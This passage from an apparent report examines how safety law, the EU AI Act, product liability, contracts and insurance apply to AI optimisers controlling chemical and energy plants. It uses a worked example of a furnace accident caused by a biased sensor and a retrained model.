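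Experiments make the claim plausible when the advice is right. Abbas and colleagues describe a test with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new nuclear plant staff. A support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

Wrong advice tends to mislead inexperienced people more than experienced ones. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, much further than that of the most experienced readers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In both studies, readers judged fixed medical images. A control-room operator can also watch how the plant responds, though a new operator may not recognise a bad response.

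Learning with AI may also leave gaps in people's skills. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but scored 17% lower in exams without it than students who had never used it. Similarly, Bainbridge noted in 1983 that the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

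A company that wants to rely on less experienced operators could use its training simulator to test whether they can keep the plant safe. It would give new and experienced operators the same faults with correct AI advice, with wrong AI advice and with the AI switched off, and compare how often each group kept the plant safe.

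## Safety and AI rules for the operating company

An operating company that lets an optimiser control its methanol column keeps every safety duty it had when people set the steam flow by hand. Most of these duties come from laws written without AI in mind. They apply because of what the plant contains, whatever software runs it.

### Major-hazard law

In the EU, the Seveso III Directive of 2012 covers sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. For methanol, the lower tier of duties starts at 500 tonnes and the stricter upper tier at 5,000. The operating company must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to the authorities that it has done so. Every covered site needs a written prevention policy. An upper-tier site also needs a safety report, which describes how a major accident could happen and shows that the company's controls are adequate.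 The company must review the report at least every five years.

The US Process Safety Management rule, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces, has a much lower threshold for flammable liquids and gases, generally 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The company must write down the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and assess what happens if the process leaves them. It must also update its hazard analysis at least every five years. The rule exempts oil and gas well drilling and servicing, and remote sites where nobody normally works, so it probably doesn't cover many of the wells that companies now optimise in closed loop.

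Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A company can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case, a document that shows how the company controls the risk of a major accident. The regulator must also accept any material change to the document.

Norway's petroleum rules mostly set goals and let companies choose the method. Where a company needs several barriers against an accident, the barriers must be sufficiently independent of one another. The company in charge of a field must also make sure its contractors follow the rules, so it can't leave the safety of an optimiser to the vendor.

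None of these regimes approves optimisers as products. An inspector can still ask how the company controls the risk that an optimiser adds.

### Management of change and retrained models

In 1974, staff at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, bypassed a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed, causing an explosion that killed 28 people. Companies now use a procedure called management of change to review modifications before making them.

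The US rule requires this procedure for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. The company must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who authorised it. It must also inform and train affected staff before the changed process starts up. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification. Under Seveso, a company must tell the authorities in advance about any modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards.

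A new valve of the same type is clearly a replacement in kind. A retrained model runs on the same computer and does the same job as the old one, but it may send different set-points for the same data. OSHA's non-binding appendix to the rule counts revisions to computer programs as changes, along with new operating conditions meant to improve yield or quality. It also lets staff adjust the process within established limits. By that reasoning, an optimiser can change a set-point within a reviewed range without further review, but a retrained model needs some review before it replaces the old one.

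A full review each time could be impractical. Liveline's 200 or so pairs of models each go through 3.2 retraining cycles a quarter, which adds up to about seven cycles a day. Its car-parts factories aren't major-hazard sites, but a chemical company with as many models would face the same number. It could instead review the retraining procedure once, including the data sources, the acceptance tests, the limits and the way back to the old model. Later cycles that follow the procedure would then need only a record of their test results. The rules don't spell out such a scheme, but it might look like this:

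| Change | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| New set-point within the approved range | Normal operation |
| Retraining on new data, with the same inputs, limits and tests | Approved procedure, with a record of the results |
| New input, reward or type of model | Full review |
| Wider limits, or a switch from advisory mode to closed loop | Full review, including the hazard analysis |

Small approved changes can add up. Suppose the procedure accepts any retrained model that keeps the reactor's average temperature within 1 K of the previous model's. Four retraining cycles could then raise the average from 350 K to 354 K, where the reactor in the earlier example had about 12 safety trips a year. At Liveline's rate, this would take less than four months. The acceptance test should therefore compare each new model with the last one that people reviewed in full.

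### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. One route to that class is through products, such as pressure equipment, that already need an outside safety assessment. The other is Annex III, a list of uses that includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

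Annex III doesn't name oil production or chemical manufacturing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explicitly exclude oil production, refining and pipelines, but include the production and treatment of natural gas. An optimiser like Fadhili's could therefore fall under Annex III if the plant were in the EU, but one like Yokkaichi's could not. A field that produces both oil and gas is harder to classify. Electricity generation is also included, except for the nuclear side of nuclear power stations.

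The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, the one on quality management.

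The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, as well as systems with a different purpose whose failure endangers people or property. Two new paragraphs, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), apply this definition to optimisers. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety".

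The draft guidelines narrow the scope considerably by covering a system only if the company using it is a critical entity. A critical entity is an organisation that a member state has designated under a separate directive because it provides an essential service. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same software is outside Annex III at a company without that status. A designated company doesn't have to tell its vendor about its status and can instead require in the purchase contract that the system meet the high-risk rules.

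The guidelines don't appear to be final yet. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the EU adopted the amendment. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even that version won't be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

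### A forecaster, an advisory twin and an optimiser

Suppose a designated energy company uses three AI systems. The first, which forecasts electricity demand so that the company can plan its output, is easy to classify. *Critical Infrastructure*, a European Commission help page with examples, places demand forecasting for grid optimisation outside the high-risk class. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that this system's errors could affect grid stability, but considers the link to any harm indirect.

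The second system is an advisory twin at a gas treatment plant that recommends how much amine to circulate. A control-room operator decides whether to follow the advice. If the twin's only purpose is to save steam, it is probably outside too, because classification under the draft depends on a system's purpose, regardless of human involvement.

The answer is less clear if the twin also warns of dangerous pressure or worn equipment, because the draft counts both kinds of monitoring as safety functions. A vendor could use the draft's examples to support either answer. A system that detects anomalies on the grid to support decisions about stability or shutdowns is high-risk. One that warns the grid control centre of an impending outage is not, because it is only one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself. A gas pipeline's predictive maintenance tool is also not high-risk, because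 separate safety systems keep working independently.

The third system is a closed-loop optimiser that sets the amine flow itself. Its main purpose is to save money, which counts against classing it as high-risk, but the exclusion covers only systems used *solely* for non-safety purposes. Under the Act, intended purpose depends partly on the vendor's instructions and sales material. A vendor that advertises its optimiser as a way to make plants safer may therefore weaken its case for the exclusion.

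The company must then ask whether a failure would endanger anyone. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that this test can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. The draft tells companies to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so an optimiser with truly independent protection is probably not covered. One with weaker protection could be. In the earlier calculation for the methanol column, a shared transmitter and poorly controlled block valves made a rupture 100 times as likely. The Act doesn't state how likely harm must be before a failure "endangers" people.

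The wording of the draft guidelines adds to the uncertainty. They would class AI in critical infrastructure as a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions. Read literally, that test excludes an optimiser that performs none of them but whose failure would be dangerous, even though the amended Act includes such systems. If the final guidelines keep this wording, a company that relies on it could still lose in court.

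Under a further exemption, a vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type of system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to keep selling old designs. A new architecture or a switch from advice to direct control would probably count as a significant change, while retraining on recent data probably wouldn't. The amendment doesn't address retraining, so vendors also have a reason to record what each update changed.

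### The case for and against a narrow scope

The main argument for leaving most optimisers out of the high-risk class is that separate equipment, above all the safety instrumented system (SIS), already protects people. Major-hazard law also covers the whole plant, including the optimiser. A second set of documents and assessments could delay fuel-saving software without making anyone much safer. The EU gave a similar reason for the amendment, saying that the old definition risked classing more systems as high-risk than their actual risk justified.

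Critics can reply that an optimiser can weaken this protection by running so close to a limit that the SIS has to act more often, or by speeding up corrosion.

The critical-entity condition is also a poor measure of danger, because governments designate companies by how badly an interruption would disrupt an essential service. A large gas plant in an empty region qualifies, while a small one next to a town may not. A chemical site with far more toxic material is outside Annex III.

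A vendor that accepts that its system falls under Annex III but claims the exception for systems without significant risk must document its reasons and register the system. A vendor that decides its optimiser isn't a safety component appears to have no such duty, so the authorities may never see its reasoning.

The case for a narrow scope is convincing where the protection is independent, which inspectors can check at a Seveso site. They have much less power over the vendor, whose training data and test results they may need to judge the optimiser. The AI Act would require the vendor to document both for a high-risk system. For other systems, the operating company has to obtain them by contract.

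### What Articles 14 and 26 would require

If an optimiser is high-risk, Article 14 governs how people oversee it. The duty falls mainly on the provider, which is usually the vendor. A company that builds an optimiser for its own use counts as its provider. The design must allow the people overseeing the system to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and override it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

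Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each set-point, so a supervised closed loop can comply. An unattended one would be harder to defend, because the Act calls for effective oversight while the system is in use. People must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For the column, the stop button would have to start safe fallback control, not just freeze the last set-point.

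Under Article 26, the operating company, as deployer, must use the system according to the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A control room where staff have to phone a colleague before switching the AI off would be difficult to reconcile with this requirement. The company must also ensure that the input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, which for an optimiser includes keeping the sensors calibrated.

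If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately and tell workers in advance that they will be subject to a high-risk system. It must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs is enough to investigate a sudden upset, but investigating corrosion that builds up over years would require a much longer record of the temperatures the optimiser chose.

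### The CISA and ACSC guidance

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and their partners issued voluntary guidance on AI in the systems that control physical equipment. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, and applies to oil and chemical plants as well as to gas and power.

The agencies treat drift as a risk to both safety and output, and note that changes to the production process can make a model less accurate. They advise companies to keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and set safe operating bounds that show when a model has drifted. The AI should write to the logs under its own identity, because otherwise an investigator might not be able to tell whether the optimiser or a control-room operator changed the steam flow.

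The agencies favour more human oversight than many companies that already run closed loops. They advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. For systems that only advise, they suggest passing recommendations through the company's existing change management process. That works for a proposal to replace a pump, but an optimiser that proposed a new set-point every 15 minutes would overwhelm the process. Where AI acts directly, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention.

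The agencies also prefer that data flow out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back into it. An advisory twin can work that way, but a closed-loop optimiser has to write to the plant. A company that hosts the optimiser in the cloud must therefore give it the kind of access the agencies want to avoid. Running it on site, subject to the control system's own limits, reduces this conflict.

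When an AI system fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control without disrupting critical operations. The agencies say each AI system creates new ways for the plant to fail, and they want companies to add these to their existing safety procedures and emergency plans. For the column, the hazard analysis would need entries such as "optimiser sends a plausible but wrong steam target" and "optimiser stops during an upset".

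The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They recommend that the operating company, the AI developer, the control-system supplier and any integrator agree in advance on who does what, to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. A vendor should disclose which AI features its product contains, and warn customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operating company should control whether the AI features are switched on.

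### Voluntary standards from Japan and DNV

The agencies observe that international AI standards are mostly written for office IT. Japan has had guidance specific to plants since 2020, when its economy ministry, labour ministry and fire agency published the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, which they revised in 2021. The guidelines cover uses of AI ranging from predicting pipe wall thickness to optimising how a plant runs.

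Under the Japanese method, a company first states what it wants the AI to achieve in use, then sets requirements for the AI's output, and finally for the data, model and software needed to produce that output. For the methanol column, the goal might be to save steam without breaking the purity limit. The output requirement might be that estimates of the methanol in the water stay within 0.2 percentage points of laboratory results. Meeting it might require training data from hot summers as well as winters, because warmer cooling water changes how the column behaves. The required rigour depends on how serious the harm could be and whether people could avoid it, so advice that an engineer checks needs less evidence than direct control.

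This gives a company and its vendor a shared way to turn a vague demand for reliable AI into tests, but it can't supply the right numbers. If the company underestimates the harm or overestimates how many errors staff will catch, every later step will require too little evidence.

DNV, the Norwegian assurance company, publishes recommended practices on similar topics. Its practice for digital twins, DNV-RP-A204, ranks a twin's capabilities from lowest to highest: describing the equipment, diagnosing problems, making predictions, recommending actions, and acting autonomously. Evonik's COMPAS, which recommends how to run a plant, would be at the second-highest level. A twin that is good enough for one level may not be good enough for the next, so a company that moves from advice to closed-loop control should reassess its twin.

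DNV-RP-0671, a separate practice for systems that contain AI, recommends making explicit claims about the system and supporting each with evidence. For the column, a claim might be that the optimiser never requests more steam than the condenser can handle. The evidence could include tests in hot weather and with a faulty pressure transmitter. Because a model and its plant both change, the company has to renew the evidence after the system goes live.

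DNV sells assurance services, so it benefits when companies adopt its practices. Its documents and the Japanese guidelines are not legally binding by themselves, but an operating company can hold a vendor to them by writing them into the purchase contract.

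## Who pays for damage: product liability, contracts and insurance

Safety rules are meant to prevent accidents. After an accident, other laws decide who pays, and the answer depends on who suffered the loss.

Suppose a chemical company in Germany buys a closed-loop optimiser for a furnace in January 2027, and the vendor retrains it remotely every quarter. A temperature sensor on the furnace tubes starts to read 10 K low. Nobody notices, and the vendor retrains the twin on the faulty readings. The retrained twin underestimates how hot the tubes get, so the optimiser raises the fuel flow from 5.0 to 5.4 tonnes an hour. The tubes run too hot for six weeks, but not hot enough to trip the safety instrumented system (SIS), and then one bursts. The fire burns a worker, the blast damages a neighbour's house, and the plant stops for a month.

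The worker's treatment, lost earnings and pain come to €500,000, and the house needs €80,000 of repairs. The furnace costs €2 million to repair, and the lost output is worth €6 million. The operating company failed to calibrate the sensor, and the vendor failed to check the sensor's data.

### The operating company answers first

The authorities turn to the operating company because it holds the permit. They can fine it or keep the furnace shut, whatever the vendor did. If firefighting water carries chemicals into a river, the EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 makes the company pay for the clean-up, even if it wasn't at fault.

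The neighbour can also claim from the company without proving fault or knowing that the plant had an optimiser. Germany's Environmental Liability Act makes the owner of a listed industrial installation liable for injuries and property damage that its heat, pressure or gases cause.

Germany's statutory accident insurance, which employers fund, pays for the worker's treatment and lost earnings, here €400,000. In return, the worker normally can't sue the employer unless the employer caused the injury on purpose. The insurance doesn't cover pain and suffering, so the worker has to claim the remaining €100,000 from someone else.

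In Britain the worker could sue the employer. A 1969 law treats an employer as negligent if it provides defective work equipment, even when the defect is the supplier's fault. Parliament wrote that law with machinery in mind, so a court might have to decide whether an optimiser counts as equipment.

Offshore law places liability even more firmly on the companies that hold the licence. Under Norway's Petroleum Act, they are liable for pollution damage even if they were not at fault. Claims go first to the licensee that runs the field, and victims can't sue most of its contractors. The EU's 2013 offshore safety directive makes licensees financially liable for environmental damage from work that others do for them. In the United States, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the leaseholder pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill, plus other damages up to a cap. The cap does not apply if the leaseholder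 or its contractor was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule.

Under these rules, victims do not have to work out which of several companies made the mistake. The operating company can try to recover the money from its vendor afterwards.

### The vendor as manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also lets injured people claim against the vendor. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs at the plant or in the cloud, and the software's developer as a manufacturer. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. A company that builds an optimiser for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

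A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. For the furnace, a court would consider the optimiser's ability to learn and the foreseeable effects of equipment connected to it. Sensors commonly drift, so the vendor would struggle to argue that a biased sensor was unforeseeable.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. The vendor can't use this defence for an update under its control, including a retrained model. If the operating company retrains the model without the vendor's consent and the change is substantial, the company counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A change can be substantial if it alters the product's performance in a way the original risk assessment didn't cover and raises the risk. Routine retraining that the vendor planned for probably isn't a substantial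 change.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, for injury and for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work. The worker and the neighbour can therefore claim from the vendor, and the neighbour could do so even if their home included an office. The operating company can't use the directive to recover the cost of the furnace or the lost month.

The accident insurer can take over the worker's claim and pursue the vendor for the €400,000 it paid. But German courts have traditionally reduced claims against an outsider by the share of blame that the protected employer would have borne. If that share were half, the vendor would owe €250,000 instead of €500,000. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, though national rules on sharing the cost still apply. Courts will have to decide how the German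 reduction fits with the directive.

### Proving the defect

The worker still has to prove that the optimiser was defective and caused the injury, and the two companies hold most of the evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

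The court must presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the worker only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The vendor can challenge any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

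The disclosure rules apply only to the parties in the case, but the plant's sensor and alarm records belong to the operating company. If the worker sues only the vendor, national law determines whether the court can order the operating company to produce those records.

The vendor can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would probably fail here, because comparing the sensor with a second instrument would have exposed the bias.

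### The start date and national laws

Member states must have the new rules in national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction to the text settled that the rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. An optimiser sold in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive, even if the accident happens in 2028, unless a substantial modification makes it a new product.

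Many countries are late. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws by late summer 2026. Twelve others had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany has since adopted its law and published it on 27 October. On 4 December the Austrian government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament.

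A delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a country writes the directive into its own law, its courts can only interpret existing law as closely to the directive as the wording allows. The national laws may also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, and that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make the presumptions easier to obtain in complex cases.

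### Negligence claims and US law

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system caused harm. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while the centre-right argues that the AI Act is enough. In the furnace case, the withdrawal matters mainly to someone who needs to prove negligence. The neighbour can already claim against both companies without proving fault.

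In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to go ahead, but that decision doesn't bind other courts. Workers' compensation usually stops an injured employee from suing the employer, which leaves the vendor as the main party to sue, much as in Germany.

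The operating company would find it no easier to recover its own losses there. In *East River* (1986), the companies that chartered four supertankers sued the maker of the ships' defective turbines for repair costs and lost income. The Supreme Court held that, under maritime product liability law, a manufacturer has no duty to a commercial customer to prevent a product from damaging only itself. Most states apply a similar rule, so the contract usually determines who bears purely financial losses. Because the furnace is separate property from the software, the company could have a stronger claim for the repair bill, but not necessarily for the lost output.

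### What the contract lets the company recover

The company's contract with the vendor therefore largely determines who pays the €8 million for the furnace and the lost month. Suppose the annual fee is €400,000, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fee and excludes lost production. The company can recover at most €400,000, or 5% of the loss. Raising the cap to five years' fees (€2 million) would cover the furnace but not the lost month.

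Published model contracts, such as the 2012 general conditions of Orgalime, a European engineering industry association, contain similar terms. Under those conditions, neither side is liable to the other for lost production or profit. The buyer must also reimburse the supplier for property damage that the product causes to third parties after delivery, unless the supplier was grossly negligent. If the neighbour won €80,000 from the vendor, a contract on these terms could require the operating company to reimburse the vendor. The 2024 directive prevents a contract from limiting what the neighbour can claim, but it still lets the two companies divide the cost between themselves.

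English courts usually enforce limits on liability that companies have agreed to. In *Transocean v Providence* (2016), a drilling rig was out of action because its owner had broken the contract. The oil company hiring the rig still couldn't recover what it had spent on idle crews and equipment, because each side had agreed to bear its own losses of that kind. German courts are stricter about liability caps in standard terms, even between companies, so it could matter whether the parties negotiated the clause individually.

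Exceptions to a liability cap can matter more than the cap. In *Triple Point v PTT* (2021), a software contract with a Thai oil company capped the vendor's liability at the contract price, except for negligence. The UK Supreme Court ruled by three to two that "negligence" included failing to do the contracted work with reasonable care. Under a similar clause, a vendor that retrained a model without checking the data might face uncapped liability.

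Vendors argue that without a cap on liability, they would have to raise their fees. If one customer in a hundred had an €8 million accident each year, full liability would cost the vendor an average of €80,000 per customer a year, a fifth of the fee. Customers can reply that the vendor controls the retraining and is best placed to prevent that kind of mistake. A higher cap for faults in the vendor's updates would be a reasonable compromise.

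Under a performance guarantee, a vendor might promise a 5% fuel saving and refund part of its fee if the plant falls short, but the guarantee doesn't cover fire damage. If the fee rises with the saving, the vendor can also earn more by running the plant closer to its limits.

The contract should name who calibrates each sensor, how often, and who checks the data before retraining, because a vague promise to "maintain the system" would leave each side blaming the other. The furnace dispute would be much simpler if the contract required the company to compare the tube sensor with a second instrument every month and barred the vendor from retraining without the latest result.

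### Knock-for-knock in oil and gas

Oil and gas companies often agree that each will cover injuries to its own employees and damage to its own property, even if the other side was negligent. This arrangement is known as knock-for-knock, and the British industry body LOGIC publishes model contracts based on it.

If the worker in the example were on a platform covered by such a contract and won €500,000 from the vendor, the operating company would have to reimburse the vendor. If the injured person were the vendor's engineer, the vendor would bear the cost. Neighbours belong to neither side, so the contracts usually leave whoever was at fault to pay their claims.

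In 2002, the House of Lords enforced such promises in a case over the Piper Alpha disaster. The platform's operating company had compensated the families of contractors' employees, and the court held that the contractors had to reimburse it, even though its insurers had already covered the payments.

Critics say that knock-for-knock weakens the incentive to be careful, because a negligent vendor doesn't pay for the customer's losses. Defenders usually reply that a small supplier couldn't insure a whole platform, and that if every supplier had to try, the same cover would be paid for many times. This argument is convincing for suppliers to a platform, but less convincing for a vendor that can change how the plant runs from its own office. The parties can exclude gross negligence from the indemnity, and Texas and Louisiana laws restrict some oilfield indemnities.

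### Property and cyber insurance

The operating company's property policy might pay to repair the furnace, minus a deductible. Business interruption cover pays for lost output, but policies for large plants often exclude the first 30 to 60 days, so a month's stoppage might not be covered at all. In that case, with a €250,000 deductible, the insurer would pay €1.75 million and the company would be left with €6.25 million in losses, before anything it recovered from the vendor. An insurer that pays for the furnace can take over the claim against the vendor, but the contract's cap still applies.

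Because software was involved, even the €1.75 million could be disputed, since many property policies exclude cyber losses. Hinshaw's *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* explains that these exclusions can apply to malicious "cyber acts" and to "cyber incidents", meaning accidental or operational errors. An insurer could argue that retraining on bad data was such an error, and the company could reply that the cause was a faulty sensor, an ordinary instrument failure.

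Coverage then depends heavily on the wording of the clause. Lockton's broker guide *Cyber Property Damage* describes LMA5400, a common London clause that still covers fire and explosion after a non-malicious incident, but not machinery breakdown or the related loss of business. The repairs would be covered because the burst tube caused a fire, but they probably wouldn't be if the tube had only bent. Another clause, LMA5401, has no exception for fire, according to BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions*.

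Energy companies may get better cover. For onshore energy property, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber Clauses* (2026) lists only a clause that confirms cover. A chemical company can't assume its plant counts as onshore energy property.

A separate cyber policy may not help. Such policies have historically excluded physical damage, as Louise Butcher of the loss adjuster McLarens told Insurance Times. A company can buy cover for physical damage from cyber events, but it should check that the cover includes mistakes as well as attacks.

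### AI exclusions

Until recently, most liability policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover harm from it by default. The law firm Fenwick notes that insurers treated cyber risk the same way before they began to exclude it. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes injury and property damage from general liability policies, another excludes them from product liability policies, and the third excludes only harms such as defamation.

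It is unclear whether Verisk's generative AI exclusions would apply to a plant optimiser. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition: a learning system or model, trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses". A language-model agent clearly fits, but a real-time optimiser that solves engineers' equations probably doesn't, because it isn't trained on data. A reinforcement learning policy is a borderline case. An insurer could call its set-points "responses", while the insured company could point out that the listed examples are text, images, audio, video and code. US courts usually interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

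The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion in 2025 that is less open to dispute. It removes claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI. Berkley designed it for policies that cover directors, fiduciaries and professional errors, and software vendors often rely on professional-error cover to pay customers. An operating company that negotiates a €2 million cap on the vendor's liability should therefore ask whether the vendor's insurance would pay that amount.

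Nobody knows how widely insurers will use these exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. No leading court case had interpreted the exclusions by July 2026. Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate cover for injury and damage from generative AI, although one, Testudo, planned to insure companies that use generative AI and not the vendors that develop it.

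Insurers are also looking at how training data can be corrupted. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, warned a Lloyd's forum about attackers who do this, but the biased furnace sensor corrupted training data without any attack.

### Records that establish the cause

Each of these disputes depends on reconstructing what happened:

| Record | What it could settle in the furnace case |
|---|---|
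| Model version and training data | Whether the biased readings shaped the model that was running |
| Live inputs and calibration dates | When the sensor went wrong and who should have noticed |
| Limits, with requested and applied set-points | Whether a limit failed to act or someone had widened it |
| Alarms, overrides and what the screens showed | Whether staff had a warning and could respond |
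| Approvals of updates | Who accepted the new model, and on what tests |

With these records, an expert can replay the decision. Suppose the tubes are safe up to a fuel flow of 5.2 tonnes an hour. Given the same live data, the old model outputs 5.0 and the retrained one 5.4, so the accident wouldn't have happened without the retraining. The expert then corrects the sensor readings and retrains the model again, and it outputs 5.1, so the accident wouldn't have happened without the biased sensor either. A court would have to divide the blame between the two companies. The replay is most reliable for the first decisions after the update, because a different fuel flow would have changed all the later readings.

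Companies should keep the records far longer than the six months the AI Act requires for some logs. Under the 2024 directive, people can generally bring claims for ten years after a product goes on sale, and for 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

A vendor that keeps fewer records may have nothing with which to rebut a presumption of defect. It can't disclose logs that don't exist, and a missing log leads directly to the presumption only where the law required one. But a court may still presume a defect if it decides that the lack of data makes proof excessively difficult for the worker.

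### Blame in the control room

The control-room operator saw a normal temperature because the display used the biased sensor. An investigator might still ask why nobody questioned the higher fuel flow. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this kind of position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the person nearest an automated system takes the blame even though they had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447.

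The aftermath of a self-driving car's fatal collision in Arizona in 2018 fits the pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had developed the system, but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Something similar has happened at ordinary plants. Two months after the Texas City explosion, BP's interim report largely blamed staff who hadn't followed procedures, well before the official investigation found failings throughout the company.

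The counterargument is that people in control rooms have real responsibilities. Police said the Arizona driver was streaming a television show on her phone. If nobody could be blamed for ignoring an alarm, staff might take less care. Employees also rarely have to pay under civil law, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. German law also limits how much an employer can recover from a careless employee.

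But the reply covers only money. An employee can still lose their job or face prosecution, and Elish's concern is whether that person could have prevented the harm. In the furnace case, that depends on whether the display showed a second temperature reading, whether anyone had told the shift about the new model, and whether staff could switch the optimiser off without asking permission. If the log showed only that someone clicked to accept the update, the control-room operator would look responsible for a fault that neither company had noticed.
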